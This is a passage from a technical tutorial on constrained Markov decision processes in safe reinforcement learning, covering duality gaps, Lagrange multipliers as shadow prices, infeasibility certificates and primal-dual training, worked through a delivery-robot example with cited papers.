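The starting probabilities μ appear in the balance equations, so a policy can become unsafe when they change. The two-position machine from the first section starts on the left with probability ¾, and its best policy moves right with probability ⅓. If the machine instead starts on the left with probability 0.9, the same policy has an expected cost of 0.9 × ⅓ − 0.1 = 0.2, above the limit of 0.

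States that the robot is never expected to visit carry a related risk. Their entries in ρ are all zero, so the formula for the policy divides zero by zero. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that any action will do in these states because the robot cannot reach them. That is true only while the starting point and the model are right, so it would be prudent to assign these states the most careful action available.

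Tercan and Ozay also show that part of the solution remains useful after the starting point changes. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual assigns a number W(s) to each state and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the limit:

minimise Σ μ(s) W(s) + λd
subject to W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) for every s and a

For a fixed λ, the smallest possible W(s) is the best return from s when each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ. The objective then equals the dual function D(λ). The starting probabilities appear only in the objective, so a solution for one set of starting probabilities still satisfies the conditions for any other set and gives an upper bound on the best return for it.

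For the two-position machine, the solution is λ = 1, W(left) = 0 and W(right) = 2. If the machine starts on the left with probability 0.6, the bound is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which equals the best return. If that probability is 0.4, the bound is 1.2 and the best return is 1. Of the three bounds that Tercan and Ozay compared numerically, this one was the tightest. It doesn't show whether the old policy is still within its limit, so the operator has to recalculate the policy's cost separately.

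### Why the gap closes

When a problem is too large to solve as a linear program, designers usually use multipliers. They then need to know whether the multiplier problem has the same optimal value as the original.

A feasible policy has d − J_c(π) ≥ 0, so its Lagrangian at any λ ≥ 0 is at least as high as its return. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the return of any feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such bound and the best feasible return. Problems that are not concave often have a gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that constrained MDPs have none if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The theorem covers both finite and continuous states and actions.

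The proof looks at how the best return changes with the limit. Let R(d) be the highest return of any policy whose expected cost is at most d. Take two limits d₁ and d₂, the best policy for each, and their occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂. For any weight w between 0 and 1, the table wρ₁ + (1 − w)ρ₂ satisfies the balance equations, because they are linear. It therefore belongs to some policy, whose return is wR(d₁) + (1 − w)R(d₂) and whose cost is at most wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂. It follows that:

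R(wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂) ≥ wR(d₁) + (1 − w)R(d₂)

So R is a concave function of the limit, although the return is not a concave function of the policy. A concave curve lies on or below a straight line that touches it at d. Let λ be the slope of that line. The slope cannot be negative, because loosening a limit never lowers the best return. For every other limit d′:

R(d′) ≤ R(d) + λ(d′ − d)

Now take any policy π, feasible or not, and let d′ be its cost J_c(π). Its return is at most R(d′), so:

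J_r(π) + λ(d − J_c(π)) ≤ R(d)

The left side is the Lagrangian. Since the inequality holds for every policy, D(λ) ≤ R(d). But D(λ) is also an upper bound on R(d), so the two are equal.

For the delivery robot, R rises linearly from 6 at a limit of 1 to 10 at a limit of 4, so its slope at 2 is 4/3. With λ = 4/3, the Lagrangian is 22/3 for both the fast and slow routes and 8/3 for staying home. The lowest upper bound is 22/3, which equals the lottery's expected reward.

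If no policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, the line touching the curve of best reward against cost limit may be vertical. Suppose a machine chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, earns √a and incurs a cost of a. With a limit of 0, it has to stand still and earns nothing. For λ ≥ ½, the upper bound on reward is 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so no finite multiplier is optimal.

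The proof is shorter for finite problems. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) explains that the occupancy measures then form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. The result follows immediately from the standard duality theorem for linear programs.

When a constraint limits a long-run average, policies with fixed action probabilities may approach the best reward without reaching it. Suppose a robot earns 1 and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it stays in room A, and earns and incurs nothing for staying in room B. Moving between the rooms incurs a cost of 1 and earns nothing. If the average cost must be at most ½, the best plan is to spend half the time in each room and almost never move. A policy with fixed action probabilities can bring the average reward arbitrarily close to ½, but it can't reach ½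 if the robot starts in room A, because the robot has to keep moving occasionally. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves that the duality gap is still zero in a broad class of such problems, in which the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run. The proof works because policies with fixed probabilities reach the polytope's interior and all its corners, even though they may miss other parts of its boundary.

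### Without randomisation

If the delivery robot may not randomise, its best feasible return is 6, but the lowest upper bound D(λ) gives is still 22/3, which leaves a gap of 4/3. Excluding randomised policies does not lower D(λ) because, for each fixed multiplier λ, at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

Without lotteries, the proof fails at the mixing step. R is then a step function, equal to 0 for limits below 1, 6 for limits from 1 up to 4, and 10 for limits of 4 or more. Because R is not concave, the multiplier method gives the value of the smallest concave function that lies on or above it.

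The loss can be much larger than 4/3. If the slow route is closed and the fast route costs 2.01, a robot that can randomise takes the fast route on 99.5% of days and earns 9.95, while one that can't randomise has to stay home and earns 0. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and worst policies.

Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with finitely many states and actions, as Feinberg proved in 2000 in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Towns are states, roads are actions, and the agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town. A deterministic policy that returns home every m steps earns a discounted total of 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + …, which is 1/(1 − γᵐ). With N towns,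 two constraints require this total to be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ), which a deterministic policy can earn only by visiting every town once before returning home.

With three towns and γ = ½, for example, the required return is 8/7. A loop through two towns earns 4/3, and leaving home for good earns 1. A randomised policy can average exactly 8/7 without finding a loop through all three towns, by choosing the short loop with probability 3/7 and otherwise leaving for good. This is why the linear program can be easy to solve even when the deterministic problem is hard.

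Approximate solutions are easier to find. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps and one cost limit. It reverses the problem by looking for the lowest-cost way to earn a required reward. It adds to each state the reward the agent still has to earn, and rounds these amounts so that there are few enough to check. The resulting policy stays within the limit and earns within ε of the best deterministic one. McMahan's 2025 method allows several limits but may exceed them slightly.

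The bound on the 2024 algorithm's running time is polynomial but grows quickly. Halving ε multiplies it by 8, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128. With two or more limits, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu show that, for limits on the running total, the optimisation is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and one limit. None of these algorithms can close the duality gap.

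### Randomness from the environment

A robot with a deterministic rule can sometimes use variation in its surroundings in place of random choice. Suppose the delivery robot measures the temperature each morning and goes fast if the reading is among the coldest third of those it expects. If temperature has no effect on near-collisions, the robot's expected reward is 22/3 and its expected cost is 2.

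Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) prove in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* that, in an atomless discounted problem with bounded rewards and costs, every policy has a deterministic counterpart with the same expected return and costs. A problem is atomless if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any transition.

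*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding et al., 2024) uses this result to prove that the duality gap is zero even when the agent may use only deterministic policies. The proof assumes an atomless discounted problem with bounded rewards and costs, and a deterministic policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. It mixes pairs of return and cost instead of the occupancy measures used earlier, because a mixture of two deterministic policies' occupancy measures may not belong to a deterministic policy. By Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem, each mixed pair has a deterministic policy that achieves it, so R is again concave. The theorem does not apply to the delivery robot in its original form, which has only one state.

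Rozada and colleagues consider the atomless condition mild because physical systems usually have continuous noise. The condition still excludes some common cases, such as a robot that always starts from the same position or a simulator without noise. Even when the theorem applies, the deterministic counterpart may have to switch actions between almost identical states, which would be hard to reproduce with a smooth neural network. The objection to lotteries also remains, since a pedestrian may not care whether a random number or an irrelevant temperature reading sent the robot down the fast route.

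### Policies in the form of a neural network

The zero-gap theorem lets the agent choose any policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues measure this restriction with a number ε. For every policy, the network must be able to produce a copy whose action probabilities differ from the original by at most ε in total in each state. Let B_r and B_c be the largest possible sizes of the reward and cost in one step. If returns, costs and limits are all multiplied by 1 − γ, so that they are averages per discounted step, the gap is at most:

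(B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε / (1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because small errors accumulate. A slightly wrong action leads the robot to different states, where it then acts differently, so the occupancy measure can shift by as much as ε/(1 − γ). The copy's average cost can then rise by up to B_c ε/(1 − γ). If we lower the limit by that amount, find the best policy for the lower limit, and train the network to copy it, the copy meets the original limit. Lowering the limit reduces the return by at most λ_ε B_c ε/(1 − γ), where λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for the lower limit, and copying reduces it by at most a further B_r ε/(1 − γ). If no policy can meet the lower limit, the multiplier is infinite and the bound is useless.

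For ordinary discounted totals, the factor should be 1/(1 − γ)². Paternain and colleagues give a single 1/(1 − γ) for these as well, but their proof omits the division by 1 − γ that turns an occupancy measure into a total. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright. With γ = 0.99, a policy that never falls earns 100. Suppose also that the network's best approximation of this policy has a 0.1% chance per step of taking an action that topples the robot for good. The probabilities of the right and wrong actions each differ from the original policy's by 0.001, so ε = 0.002. The network's policy earns about 91, a loss of 9. The single factor would allow a loss of at most 0.2, and the squared factor allows up to 20.

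Many networks used in practice don't satisfy the assumption with a small ε. Paternain and colleagues concede that these networks often output only the mean, or the mean and variance, of a distribution over actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a single bell curve over steering angles can't represent an even choice between them, and its mean may steer the robot straight at the obstacle.

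They tested the effect of a restricted policy on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the algorithm solved the problem exactly for each multiplier, the gap practically vanished. They then forced the agent to behave identically within each group of neighbouring squares. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and when the groups were very large, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

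## What a multiplier proves about the trade-off

Solving a constrained problem with a multiplier produces a value for the multiplier as well as a policy. We can use this value to prove an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy, including those nobody has tried, or even to prove that no policy is feasible. The proofs are short, but most rely on a maximum over all policies, which a learning algorithm seldom finds exactly.

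### Ceilings on reward

As the previous section showed, D(λ) is a ceiling on the return of every feasible policy. With a limit of 2, the delivery robot's choices have these Lagrangian values:

| λ | Fast route | Slow route | Stay home | Ceiling D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 4/3 | 7⅓ | 7⅓ | 2⅔ | 7⅓ |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

A lottery's value is the weighted average of the values of its choices, so the largest value in a row is also the maximum over all policies. Multipliers of 1 and 2 both give an upper bound of 8 on what any feasible policy can earn. The lowest upper bound is 7⅓, at λ = 4/3, which equals what the lottery earns.

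A ceiling is valid even if its multiplier is not the best one. Suppose an operator has a feasible policy that earns 7 and has not considered the lottery. The ceiling at λ = 1 proves that further searching can add at most 1 to the reward, and the ceiling at λ = 4/3 lowers that maximum gain to ⅓.

If a feasible policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ, its return is exactly λ(d − J_c(π)) below the ceiling. At λ = 2, the robot goes slow every day and leaves one unit of permitted cost unused, so its return is at most 2 below the best. The true shortfall is 4/3. The policy is also optimal for a limit equal to its own cost, because the formula then gives a gap of zero.

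Maximising once at a given λ also gives a ceiling for every other limit, because the limit appears in D(λ) only in the term λd. Changing the limit from d to d′ changes the ceiling by λ(d′ − d). At λ = 4/3, the ceiling for a limit of 3 is 8⅔, which the robot can reach. The ceiling for a limit of 5 is 11⅓, which is valid but not very useful, because the robot can never earn more than 10.

### The price of changing the limit

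Up to a limit of d = 1, the best return R(d) rises by 6 per unit of d, as the robot replaces days at home with slow days. Between 1 and 4, it rises by 4/3 per unit, as fast days replace slow ones. Above 4, it stays at 10.

These slopes are the optimal multipliers. They satisfy the inequality from the previous section's proof that the duality gap is zero:

R(d′) ≤ R(d) + λ(d′ − d)

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in constrained MDPs with any number of limits, multipliers satisfy this inequality for every d′ if and only if they are optimal. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses the same fact to analyse learning algorithms. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price.

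A shadow price applies to the best policy under the new limit. Lee (2026) stresses in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that it does not predict how the old policy will perform. Raising the robot's limit from 2 to 2.3 adds 0.4 to the reward only if the robot raises its probability of going fast from 33% to 43%.

Lee also warns that the multiplier is reliable only for predicting the effect of small changes in a limit. In a constrained MDP, the inequality above gives the direction of the error. Loosening a limit gains at most λ per unit, and tightening it loses at least λ per unit. Raising the robot's limit from 2 to 5 gains 2⅔, compared with a predicted 4. Lowering it from 2 to ½ loses 4⅓, compared with a predicted 2. An operator can therefore use the multiplier to rule out large gains from a looser limit, but not to show that a much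 stricter limit would lose little.

At a limit of exactly 1, the slope of the optimal value changes from 6 to 4/3, and every multiplier between these values is optimal. Tightening the limit by 0.1 lowers the optimal value by 0.6, while loosening it by 0.1 raises the value by about 0.13. A solver may return a multiplier of 3, which predicts a change of 0.3 either way and so underestimates the loss from tightening and overestimates the gain from loosening.

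Overlapping limits cause a similar ambiguity. Suppose two sensors record the same near-collisions and the designer gives each a limit of 2. Any two nonnegative multipliers that add to 4/3 are optimal. A solver might return 4/3 for one sensor's limit and 0 for the other's. Yet loosening either limit alone gains nothing, because the other still applies.

### Unused limits

If the best policy leaves part of a limit unused, that limit's optimal multiplier is zero. To see this for one limit, let π* be the best feasible policy and λ* an optimal multiplier. The Lagrangian of π* is at most D(λ*), which equals J_r(π*), so:

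λ*(d − J_c(π*)) ≤ 0

The multiplier times the unused part of the limit is zero, so at least one of the two must be zero. Textbooks call this complementary slackness. With several limits, these products add up to zero, and none is negative, so each must be zero. If the delivery robot's limit is 5, it goes fast every day at a cost of 4, which leaves 1 unused, so the multiplier is zero.

A positive optimal multiplier therefore proves that every optimal policy uses up the whole limit, but a zero multiplier doesn't prove that an optimal policy leaves some of it unused. When the limit is 4, for example, the fast route uses all of it, yet zero is still an optimal multiplier because a looser limit would add no reward.

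If a training run ends with the multiplier well above zero and the cost well below the limit, the policy and the multiplier can't both be optimal.

### Proving that no policy is feasible

Now suppose the robot can't stay home and the limit is 0.5. At λ = 2, the Lagrangian is 10 + 2(0.5 − 4) = 3 for the fast route and 6 + 2(0.5 − 1) = 5 for the slow one, so a feasible policy could earn at most 5. But every policy is a mixture of routes that earn 6 and 10, so it earns at least 6 and can't be feasible.

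With one limit, the operator could reach this conclusion more directly by noticing that the lowest possible cost is 1. Multipliers are more helpful when limits conflict. Suppose the slow route makes three parcels late each day and the fast route none, and the robot may have at most 2 near-collisions and 1 late parcel a day on average. It can meet the collision limit by going slow and the lateness limit by going fast. But near-collisions and late parcels add up to 4 a day on either route, and therefore on any mixture of the two. The limits add up to 3, so no policy can meet both.

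The proof gave each limit a weight of 1. Mathematicians call such a set of weights a Farkas certificate, and anyone can check it without repeating the search that found it. *Goldfarb-Idnani Revisited* (2026) shows that when a well-known optimisation algorithm gets stuck on an infeasible problem, it has already computed such weights, so its report of infeasibility is a proof that no solution exists.

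Methods that adjust multipliers step by step can also produce certificates. *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (2021) proves that, for one such method, the direction in which the multipliers grow is a certificate when no solution exists. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) has a related result for constrained MDPs. The change from one iteration to the next approaches the smallest shift of the constraints that would make the problem feasible. The paper measures this shift in occupancy measures, but a designer can use it as a guide to which limits to relax. If the shift is measured in the limits themselves, the relaxation with the smallest total squared change adds ½ to each of the two conflicting limits, and the robot then takes each route half the time.

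A multiplier that keeps rising during ordinary training is much weaker evidence that the problem is infeasible. Suppose the robot can stay home, but its learning algorithm never tries that. The robot's cost never falls below 1, so with a limit of 0.5 the multiplier rises for as long as training lasts, even though the problem is feasible.

### How high the price can be

A policy with room to spare puts a bound on the price. Suppose the cost of some policy π̄ is below the limit by φ > 0. Its Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier is at most R(d), so J_r(π̄) + λ*φ ≤ R(d), and therefore:

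λ* ≤ (R(d) − J_r(π̄)) / φ

With a limit of 2, staying home has a return of 0 and a margin of 2, so the optimal multiplier is at most 11/3. The slow route has a return of 6 and a margin of 1, which lowers the bound to 4/3, the multiplier's exact value. An operator who doesn't know R(d) can use any upper bound on it instead. With the upper bound of 8 from λ = 1, the slow route's return and margin imply that the optimal multiplier is at most 2.

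*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that the optimal multiplier in a constrained MDP is bounded if a strictly feasible policy exists. With several limits, the bound applies to the sum of the multipliers. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives the bound as 1/φ when returns lie between 0 and 1 and one policy meets every limit with a margin of φ. A margin of 0.01 therefore allows multipliers up to 100. With no margin, there may be no bound. For example, if the delivery robot's limit is 0, it has to stay home, and every multiplier of 6 or more is optimal.

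The bound matters because training algorithms often cap the multiplier, and a cap below the optimal multiplier can let the agent exceed the limit. With a cap of Λ, the agent in effect maximises its return minus Λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the robot that can stay home has a cost limit of 0.5. Its best feasible policy goes slow half the time for a return of 3, and the optimal multiplier is 6. If the cap is 5, going slow every day gives a return of 6 minus a penalty of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The result is 3.5, which is more than 3, so the agent prefers a policy with twice the permitted cost. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for machine learning with a separate constraint at every data point, where capping the multipliers amounts to relaxing a few of the constraints. The paper presents this as an advantage because it keeps a few very strict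 constraints from distorting the result. A designer who caps the multiplier on a safety limit would at least want to know that the cap can relax the limit.

### Ties at the correct price

In the first section's example, even the optimal multiplier does not identify a safe policy, because both routes and all their mixtures tie. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) argue in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such ties should be widespread. Every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but other policies may do so too. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, some deterministic policy that doesn't solve it must tie with them, because fixing the multiplier leaves an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. In their example of a robot monitoring several places, all policies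 tie.

Deriving a multiplier from a policy is no more informative. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the expected cost is below the limit and as large as possible if it is above. A robot with an expected cost of 2.01 gets the same multiplier as one with a cost of 4. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and propose an update that avoids it. Most training algorithms avoid the jump by changing the multiplier in small steps, but its value then depends on past violations as well as the current policy.

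### Ceilings from unfinished training

Suppose training at λ = 1 stops too early, with a robot that always goes slow, and the program reports a Lagrangian of 7. Anyone who mistakes this for D(1), which is actually 8, will conclude that no feasible policy earns more than 7, but the lottery earns 7⅓.

The Lagrangian of a trained policy is never higher than the maximum over all policies, so incomplete training always makes the reported ceiling too low. The same error can produce false proofs of infeasibility. Even perfect training of a neural network would give a ceiling only for the policies that the network can represent.

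A valid ceiling needs a bound from above. When the environment is known, the dual linear program from the previous section provides one. Any numbers W(s) that satisfy its inequalities give the ceiling Σ μ(s) W(s) + λd, even if they are not the best such numbers. Approximate values can also be repaired. Suppose a neural network produces values W(s) that violate the inequalities by at most e:

W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) − e

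Adding e/(1 − γ) to every W(s) raises the left side by e/(1 − γ) and the right side by γ times as much. The difference is e, just enough to make up for the violation. At γ = 0.99, a violation of 0.1 raises the ceiling by 10. But e has to be the largest violation over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried. In an unknown environment, ordinary training data can't establish that maximum without further assumptions.

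Errors in the estimated cost do similar damage. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), researchers trained simulated robots from camera images. They first adjusted the multiplier using a neural network's predictions of future cost, but the predictions were too biased for the robots to learn safe policies, so they switched to the cost recorded in each training episode.

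A faulty sensor, like the one in the section on testing, also distorts the multiplier. If it misses 60% of near-collisions, the fast route's recorded cost is 1.6, so the route appears to stay below the limit of 2 and the optimal multiplier is zero.

### Multipliers in experiments

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a fixed multiplier affects return and cost on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs for each, and plotted average return against average cost. From these results, they chose the best fixed multiplier for each of two limits per task and trained new agents with those multipliers.

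The average cost was over the limit in 7 of the 16 cases. In others, most of the limit went unused. On the four running tasks with a limit of 25, average costs ranged from 0.5 to 6.3. All the multipliers were positive, so these results fail the complementary slackness check. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the deviations to smoothing their curves, and also found large differences between runs with the same settings.

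At each update in these experiments, the program rescales the gradient of the cost to the same length as the gradient of the reward. If β is the scaling factor, the effective weight on each unit of cost is λβ, and β changes during training. A reader therefore can't tell from the multiplier λ alone how much reward the agent would give up to avoid one unit of cost.

The slope of the measured curve is easier to interpret. On a task where a robot moves in a circle, the return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levels off, so a limit of 10 reduces the return much more than a limit of 100 does. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms at several limits because the best method in their comparison often changed with the limit.

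For a one-legged hopping robot, the measured curve of return against cost is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The true curve of best returns can't have this shape, because it is concave. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose between a policy with a cost of 25 and one with a cost well above 300 would give a higher average return than the measured curve shows at the same average cost. Unless the shape is due to noise, the policies in the flatter stretch were not the best available.

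### Price and danger

Multiplying every reward by 100 would multiply every slope by 100 without making any policy safer or more dangerous. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the running tasks are more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their slopes are steeper, but this doesn't follow from the slopes alone. They also attribute the difference in slope to scale, since returns are in the thousands on the running tasks and mostly below 50 on the navigation tasks. They caution that a steeper slope does not mean that a task is harder to learn.

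Even within one task, the multiplier shows only how much reward the robot gives up by satisfying the constraint, not how dangerous the routes are. If the delivery robot's fast route earned a reward of 6.3 instead of 10, the multiplier at a limit of 2 would fall from 4/3 to 0.1, even though the near-collisions on each route would be the same. Chen and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a measure of how hard a constraint is to satisfy, but here the limit is equally easy to satisfy with either reward. The multiplier may also change when the hazards change, so an operator who sees it change needs other evidence to find out why.

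### Deciding which limits to relax

When limits conflict, somebody has to decide which to relax. In *Counterfactual Programming for Optimal Control*, Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro (2020) propose that the designer specify a penalty h(u), in units of reward, for raising a limit by u. The best compromise maximises R(d + u) − h(u). If R and h are smooth, a small further increase at the best u > 0 raises R and h by the same amount, so the multiplier equals the slope of h. An algorithm can therefore adjust the limit while it solves the problem, instead of solving it again for every possible limit.

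Suppose the limit is 2, the penalty for relaxing it by u is h(u) = u², and the multiplier is 4/3. The slope of h, 2u, equals the multiplier at u = ⅔, so the limit rises to 2⅔ and the best return rises from 7⅓ to about 8.22. Subtracting the penalty of about 0.44 leaves a net gain of about 0.44.

Chamon and colleagues prove their result for convex problems and illustrate it with an agent crossing terrain with varying friction. The agent is initially required to arrive in a single step without using any energy, which is impossible, so the algorithm relaxes the requirements until they are achievable. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (2023) applies the approach to machine learning more broadly. Ding and colleagues extend it to constrained MDPs, where the concavity of R replaces the convexity assumption. Their method requires a strictly feasible policy only for some relaxed version of the limits.

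In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to spend at least a set amount of time in each of two areas and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. It could not meet both minimums. The learned policy neglected the third area unless the minimums were relaxed, in which case it divided the robot's time among all three.

The limit with the larger multiplier is not necessarily the one to relax more. For example, the robot that can't stay home has limits of 2 near-collisions and 1 late parcel. If the designer sets a penalty of 9u² for raising the near-collision limit by u and v² for raising the late-parcel limit by v, the best compromise raises them by 1/6 and 5/6, and the robot goes fast on 39% of days. The near-collision limit has the larger multiplier, 3 compared with 5/3, but it rises less because the designer penalized relaxing it more heavily.

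Some programs relax limits without the designer asking for it. If h(u) = βu²/2, the slope of h is βu, and setting it equal to the multiplier gives u = λ/β, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows for neural networks trained under constraints. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, explains that an algorithm doesn't need to keep track of u, because a quadratic relaxation cost is equivalent to a quadratic penalty on the multipliers. For a single limit, the function to minimise becomes:

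D(λ) + λ² / (2β)

A programmer who adds such a penalty to keep the multiplier from growing too large also raises the limit by λ/β. The limit returns to its original value only as β goes to infinity and the penalty vanishes.

The choice of h matters as much as the multiplier. With h(u) = 0.1u², the delivery robot's limit rises from 2 to 4 and the robot goes fast every day. Choosing h is therefore much like setting a fixed penalty for collisions, which constraints were supposed to make unnecessary. Chamon and colleagues argue that their approach at least makes the trade-off explicit, whereas designers usually choose penalty weights by trial and error. This is an advantage for requirements such as punctuality. The argument is less convincing for injuries, because for a given h the limit rises furthest where causing harm increases reward the most. An operator may prefer to keep such a limit fixed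 and treat a proof of infeasibility as a reason to change the task.

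## Training with multipliers that adjust themselves

When an environment is unknown or too large for a linear program, the designer can search for a policy and a multiplier at the same time. The agent trains with the current multiplier as the weight on cost, and the multiplier rises when the agent's cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. This primal-dual method is simple and popular, but it can end with an unsafe policy even when the average cost over training is within the limit.

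### The loop

The program starts with a policy π₀ and a multiplier λ₀ and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy πₖ for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the episodes' total costs to estimate J_c(πₖ).
3. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, using r(s, a) − λₖc(s, a) as the reward.
4. Update the multiplier: λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(J_c(πₖ) − d)).

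The multiplier rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. If πₖ maximises the Lagrangian at λₖ, then d − J_c(πₖ) is a subgradient of the dual function at λₖ, so step 4 moves the multiplier towards the value that gives the tightest upper bound on reward.

The loop has two learning rates, one for the policy and one, η, for the multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that convergence proofs have relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy. This gives the agent time to adapt to each value of the multiplier, but it may use many unsafe policies before the multiplier is large enough. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a multiplier that reacts too strongly makes the agent overcautious. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the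 widely used software package OmniSafe, warns that too high a starting value for the multiplier has the same effect.

A large multiplier also makes the policy's updates larger, which can destabilise learning, so Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 4, reward has a weight of 20% and cost 80%. They also train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because a single prediction of r − λc would go out of date whenever λ changed.

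### Adding up the excess

Suppose the delivery robot knows its routes and each morning takes the best one at the current multiplier. The limit is 2, the multiplier starts at 0 and η is 0.1. A fast day, with a cost of 4, adds 0.2 to the multiplier, and a slow day, with a cost of 1, subtracts 0.1. The robot takes the fast route for seven days, until the multiplier reaches 1.4 and the slow route becomes the better choice. It soon settles into a cycle of one fast day and two slow ones. Although the robot never uses the best lottery, its average cost over the cycle is 2 and its average reward is 7⅓, the same as the lottery's.

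In the first seven days the robot exceeded its limit by 14 units in total, and the multiplier rose by 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. This relationship holds in general as an inequality. The update never sets the multiplier lower than λₖ + η(J_c(πₖ) − d), so adding up K updates gives:

Σ (J_c(πₖ) − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ₀) / η

Suppose the multiplier starts at 0, never goes above 5, and has a step size of 0.01. The total excess is then at most 500 units. If the program updates the multiplier after every episode, the excess averages at most 0.05 units per episode over 10,000 episodes.

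This bound holds however well or badly the agent learns. An operator can calculate it from the training log, and if the updates use recorded costs, it applies to the recorded costs themselves. But it depends on the number of updates. With 20 episodes per update, 10,000 episodes give only 500 updates, so the same 500 units allow an average excess of 1 per episode.

A cap on the multiplier invalidates the bound, because the program discards any excess that would push the multiplier past the cap. In the previous section's example, with a limit of 0.5 and a cap of 5, the robot goes slow every day and exceeds the limit by 0.5 a day for as long as it runs, while the multiplier stays at 5.

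### Why the multiplier stops rising

Without a cap, the bound is useful only if the multiplier stays low. Suppose some policy π̄ has a cost below the limit by φ > 0, and the agent always uses a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the current multiplier. Then:

J_r(πₖ) + λₖ(d − J_c(πₖ)) ≥ J_r(π̄) + λₖφ

Let G be the largest amount by which any policy's return exceeds that of π̄. If λₖ is greater than G/φ, the right side is greater than J_r(πₖ), so πₖ must have a cost below the limit and the multiplier must fall. For the delivery robot, going slow every day gives G = 4 and φ = 1. The multiplier falls whenever it is above 4, and one update adds at most 0.2, so it can never exceed 4.2.

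Queueing theorists call this kind of reasoning a Lyapunov drift argument. The ratio λ/η behaves like the length of a queue with J_c(πₖ) arrivals in each period and capacity to serve d. If the queue tends to shrink whenever it is long, it cannot grow forever. With several limits, each has its own queue, and the usual proof tracks the sum of the squared queue lengths, which serves as the Lyapunov function. The drift is the expected change in this sum from one period to the next.

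The squares also limit the loss of reward. Write gₖ for J_c(πₖ) − d and let B be its largest possible size. Squaring the update gives:

λₖ₊₁² ≤ λₖ² + 2ηλₖgₖ + η²B²

Because πₖ maximises the Lagrangian, J_r(πₖ) − λₖgₖ is at least the best feasible return R(d), so λₖgₖ is at most J_r(πₖ) − R(d). Substituting this and adding up the updates from λ₀ = 0 gives:

average of J_r(πₖ) ≥ R(d) − ηB²/2

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove the same bound for long-run averages. A larger step size reduces the total excess allowed but increases the possible loss of reward. With η = 0.1 and B = 2, the robot can lose at most 0.2 reward per day on average.

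A neural network trained in small steps doesn't maximise the Lagrangian, so its multiplier may rise further than this argument allows. The tolls in the first section were a Lyapunov function of the driver's position, and they limited the cost of each trip. A Lyapunov function of the multiplier limits only the average cost over training, so cautious policies can make up for dangerous ones.

### The monitoring problem

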